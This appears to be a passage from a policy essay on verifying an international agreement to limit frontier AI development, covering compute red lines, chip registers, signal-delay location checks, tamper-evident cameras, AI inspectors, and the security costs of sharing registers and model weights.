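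A limit on physical protection could still allow some defences. The ABM Treaty allowed each side up to 100 interceptors at a site, and a similar limit could permit enough defences to stop a few drones but not a great power's missiles. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting interceptors, but nobody can count the weaknesses in a network. Militias also lag further behind superpowers in missiles than in hacking, though large swarms of cheap drones may be narrowing the gap.

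If the agreement sets no maximum on how securely weights are protected, theft becomes less of a problem, but a worried rival loses espionage and covert sabotage as milder alternatives to a strike. The rival would have to rely on what inspectors told it, so the quality of inspection matters more than in the original draft.

### A red line that inspectors can count

The draft still needs to specify what would justify a response. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposes moving the red line from automated AI research to an earlier step that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support the policy, are also open to earlier lines. If automated research proves too close to superintelligence to leave time for a response, they expect that better transparency could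 help states commit to red lines with wider safety margins.

Abecassis later helped to write the most detailed version, the agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Groups of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in declared facilities. States would have 120 days to register them, and would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Chips gathered in a few places are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, and Scher and colleagues think this helps deterrence by denial.

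A limit on computing is only as effective as its monitoring. By one estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours, and 100,000 would take less than three. An inspector who visited once a month could miss the whole violation, so monitoring has to be continuous.

Better algorithms also weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same margin of safety, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate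 mechanisms for checking such restrictions, including ways of detecting covert projects.

The illustrative agreement could adopt the register without the prohibition, for example by requiring each state to announce any training run above 10^27 operations before starting it. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 117 days for a run of that size, so a rival that discovered an unannounced run early would have time to protest, threaten or act. A site three times as large would need 39 days. A higher limit gives more warning of each violation, but it also lets states build much more capable models without breaking any rule.

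Inspectors could start counting chips at large declared sites almost immediately, but the prohibition is much further off. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded their proposed limit. Officials who might agree to leave a data centre without a bunker would have to agree to stop training frontier models altogether.

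### Cameras, chip records and AI inspectors

Hendrycks and Khoja point to location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres as ways to verify that states are complying. Some measures of this kind were much closer to use than others in 2026:

| Measure | What it can establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Chips are present and working | Usable now |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Chips have not moved | Used for nuclear material; the best models are not on sale |
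| Chip register | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Possible with ordinary engineering |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototype, with a commercial version in development |
| AI inspector | What the chips are computing | Research |

Visits are the most reliable of these, but a determined owner can stage what inspectors see. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that machines run and to know in advance whom they will meet.

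A tamper-evident camera sits in a sealed container that shows whether anyone has opened it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that equipment for verifying agreements should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's, but need not be tamper-proof. A state can always break a camera in its own building, but the damage gives the other side a reason to demand an explanation. Fake video feeds are a harder problem, because AI can now generate them in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing every camera in view of another and giving each a cryptographic certificate to prove that the footage came from it. Laser scanners could watch the same area, so a cheat would have to fool several systems at once.

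A chip register lists the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. It would supply the number missing from the original draft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread training across many sites while the chip supply chain stays narrow.

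To check the register from a distance, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have tested a simple version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require exported chips to have some form of location check. The method can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse. Owners can also route messages over unusually fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of the timing server.

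These tools mostly come from work on American export controls, where the American government sets the rules and an American company designs the chip. In an agreement between rivals, China would have to trust servers run by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust whatever Chinese manufacturers put in their own chips.

None of this reveals what the chips are computing. An AI inspector would read a laboratory's code and records, compare them with the rules and report only whether the laboratory was complying. Radiation detectors similarly helped inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles tell banned missiles from permitted ones without opening the canisters. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that such checks rely on.

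A yes-or-no verdict reveals almost nothing. One verdict a day for ten years comes to 3,650 bits, while a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion. But a verdict without reasons is hard to act on. If 2% of the activities the AI inspects break the rules, and it catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about 28% of its alarms would be real. A government would want to see the evidence before it threatened anyone, but the laboratory wanted to keep that evidence secret.

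Both states would also have to trust the AI and the computers it ran on. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that states could eventually build small computing clusters that both had checked and secured, but warn that it will probably remain possible to evade technical monitoring until research makes substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the verification of AI agreements as a newly emerged field.

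### What the repairs make worse

The register helps thieves and attackers as well as inspectors. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, it would record each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and the connections between them. Inspectors might also receive floor plans and the names of staff who would guide them. The location of a very large site gives away little, since satellites can find it anyway. Floor plans and names are more useful to someone who wants to recruit an employee or cut the power. States could publish the locations of large sites and restrict the rest to inspectors. The parties to the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons set a precedent by exchanging site diagrams and coordinates under a classified agreement.

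Monitoring can also create new copies of the weights. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking data out of a training facility, but they would also require states to give the monitoring body copies of a model on request, including the finished version. The limit they propose keeps those models fairly small. If the illustrative agreement applied the same rule to frontier models, the monitoring body would hold both countries' best models and would need better security than either country's laboratories. Inspectors should instead examine the weights where they are stored.

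States will probably have to rely on people to find undeclared sites. Three of the six approaches Baker and colleagues describe are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires much new technology. But a confidential channel for American researchers to report to Chinese inspectors would look to the FBI like a way to recruit spies, and it might sometimes be used for that. Reports to a joint body would be easier to accept if both governments trusted the body to protect its sources.

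The amended agreement would be harder to cheat on and less inviting to thieves than the original. It would also require much more of officials, including a full inventory of chips, advance notice of the largest training runs and constant foreign surveillance of their most valuable laboratories. They might have accepted the original draft because it required so little.

### Questions for any such clause

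- Does the clause expose the building, the weights or both?
- Is each level of security a minimum or a maximum, and who certifies it?
- What exactly would justify a response, and would a rival see it in time?
- How long would a violation take, and how often does anyone check?
- How would inspectors find a site that nobody had declared?
- May a laboratory repair a weakness after catching an intruder?
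- Who receives the information that each state discloses, and what could a thief do with it?
- Which sites and defences are exempt, and could frontier research move there?
- How well protected could a state be on the day it left the agreement?
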